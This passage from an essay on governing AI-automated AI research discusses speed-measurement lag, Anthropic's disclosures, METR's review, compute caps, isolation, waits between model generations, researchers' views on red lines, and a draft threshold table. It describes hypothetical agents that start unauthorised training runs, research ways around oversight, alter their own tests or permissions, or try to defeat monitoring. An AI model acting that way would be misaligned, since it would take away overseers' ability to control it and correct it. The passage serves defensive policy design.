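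Measurements of speed also lag behind the true pace. Suppose a laboratory tracks its average pace over the past 12 months, and its true pace suddenly triples. Six months later, the average is only double the old pace, because half the period it covers came before the change. By then the laboratory has made progress that would previously have taken 18 months. Anthropic had a similar problem. In its October filing, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

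Anthropic's policy accounts for the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But an expected doubling is harder for outsiders to check. Forecasts for future models are among the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

METR, the outside reviewer, also thought the risk was low at a time when Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. A threshold at this level is useful for starting preparations, but a rule that halted all research there would have stopped work on models that METR considered low-risk.

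Autonomy is no easier to measure. METR did not think that Anthropic's February report, with its survey of 16 staff, adequately supported its conclusion.

### Safeguards against unsupervised research

Safeguards against autonomous research should help people notice flaws before they reach a successor system, and limit what agents can do in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues want developers to thoroughly understand their training methods, safeguards and risk tests by the time agents automate most research. Developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. People who understand the systems should therefore review the decisions that matter most for safety.

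Clymer and colleagues also want developers to be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or researching ways around oversight. They suggest monitoring, caps on compute for experiments and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents after suspicious activity. These measures have to work even if the agents try to defeat them.

A laboratory can easily set a cap that allows too much computing. If each of the invented laboratory's 400 weekly experiments used its full allowance of 1,000 chip-hours, the agents would use 400,000 chip-hours a week without human approval. The laboratory needs a cap on total chip-hours as well as on each experiment.

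Isolation limits what agents can reach. Agents that write training data shouldn't be able to change the tests for the model trained on that data. Agents that check one another's work need separate channels that people control, unlike the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began a project on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. It is sensible to consider configurations because the same model can be fairly safe as a coding assistant and much riskier once it can write training data, launch runs and approve its own changes. A threshold based only on the model would treat these uses alike.

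### Safeguards against excessive speed

If AI improves too quickly for people outside a laboratory to prepare, reviewing each decision well does little to help them. To address rapid improvement, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Governments could test those models continuously, survey technical staff and obtain legal powers to intervene quickly.

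Clymer and colleagues also recommend protection against theft at this point, because a stolen model might keep improving itself with little human help. Google ties its strongest security to automation for much the same reason. Security should therefore depend on how much expertise a thief would need to improve the model, whether the threshold refers to autonomy or to speed.

Outside reporting works better if someone other than the developer does the measuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one frontier developer's blueprint, under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would measure recursive self-improvement. The blueprint would also override state AI laws, so critics could accept the measurement and still reject the blueprint as a whole.

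Reporting doesn't slow research, but a compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor limits the pace directly. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, although *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

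A fixed wait between model generations slows a fast development cycle more than a slow one. If a laboratory takes 90 days to build each model, a 14-day wait reduces its pace by about 13%. If better software cuts the building time to 14 days, the same wait halves the pace. Even if building took no time, the 14-day wait would limit the laboratory to 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. But each generation could still be a large advance, and the laboratory can keep using its previous model during the wait.

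Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies need to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits are much more credible if a laboratory wants time for serious safety research.

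Anthropic's wait applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities, so the new model can help with safety research immediately. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It seems a delay can produce useful work, though it is unclear from the total how many of the problems were serious.

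*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The length of a delay would then depend on the safety work, whereas a fixed 14-day wait ends even if no one has learned anything.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a broader limit, on when developers in a country may build AI above a set level of capability. It would apply equally to human-led teams and autonomous agents, because it depends only on what they build and when. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this kind of pacing.

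Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and they offered their thresholds as goals to prepare for, not as triggers for action. If AI doubles the rate of progress, a laboratory that starts preparing only when it crosses a threshold will make more than four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate before it is ready.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

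A red line is a stricter kind of threshold, and crossing it is meant to bring a large response from developers or governments. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about the idea in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

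They were nevertheless split on whether red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency measures. Some objected that a precise threshold, such as a test score, becomes a poorer measure of the danger it is supposed to detect, and that a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Others worried that a line set too early could stop beneficial work and one set too late would be useless.

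Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. The sample wasn't random, and those who took part may have had stronger views on the subject than those who didn't. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. They are better evidence of the objections researchers will raise to a threshold than of how many researchers hold them.

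Transparency alone wouldn't answer all of these objections. A government that learned a laboratory had tripled its pace would still have to decide what to do, and without a threshold it would have to do so in a hurry. The interviews do support starting with reports, which do little harm if a threshold turns out to be too low. Seventeen participants expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems internal. If they are right, a threshold that applied only at public release could miss the models doing the research.

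### Writing the threshold

A threshold can meet some of the objection about precision by referring to decisions and records an assessor can inspect, instead of to a test score. The following is one possible version:

| What triggers it | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| The credible range for acceleration includes 2 | Report its pace and its internal models to an outside body, and wait 60 days before a new model does capabilities research |
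| Agents can change training data, safety tests, their own permissions or the model they run on without a person's agreement | Isolate the agents and restore informed review of those changes |
| Both of these | Keep new models away from work on their successors until outside evaluators agree |

This version would have applied to Anthropic in October 2026 because of its speed, without requiring anyone to decide whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. It would not apply to the April project, provided people decided what to do with the results. It would also cover some fast teams that were doing nothing dangerous, and the 60-day wait could put them at a considerable disadvantage if their rivals faced no such rule.

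The figure of 2 and the 60-day wait are judgement calls, and a government that would struggle to respond quickly might want a lower trigger or a longer wait. The outside body would also need access to unreleased models and permission to publish its main evidence, because otherwise the laboratory would supply both the estimate and the evidence for it.

The invented laboratory would trigger the autonomy rule because every new model that passes its tests automatically replaces the model running all 3,000 agents. To fix this, the laboratory could require informed review of each replacement. It would also have to separate the agents that write the tests from those that grade them, and return decisions about changes to training data to people.
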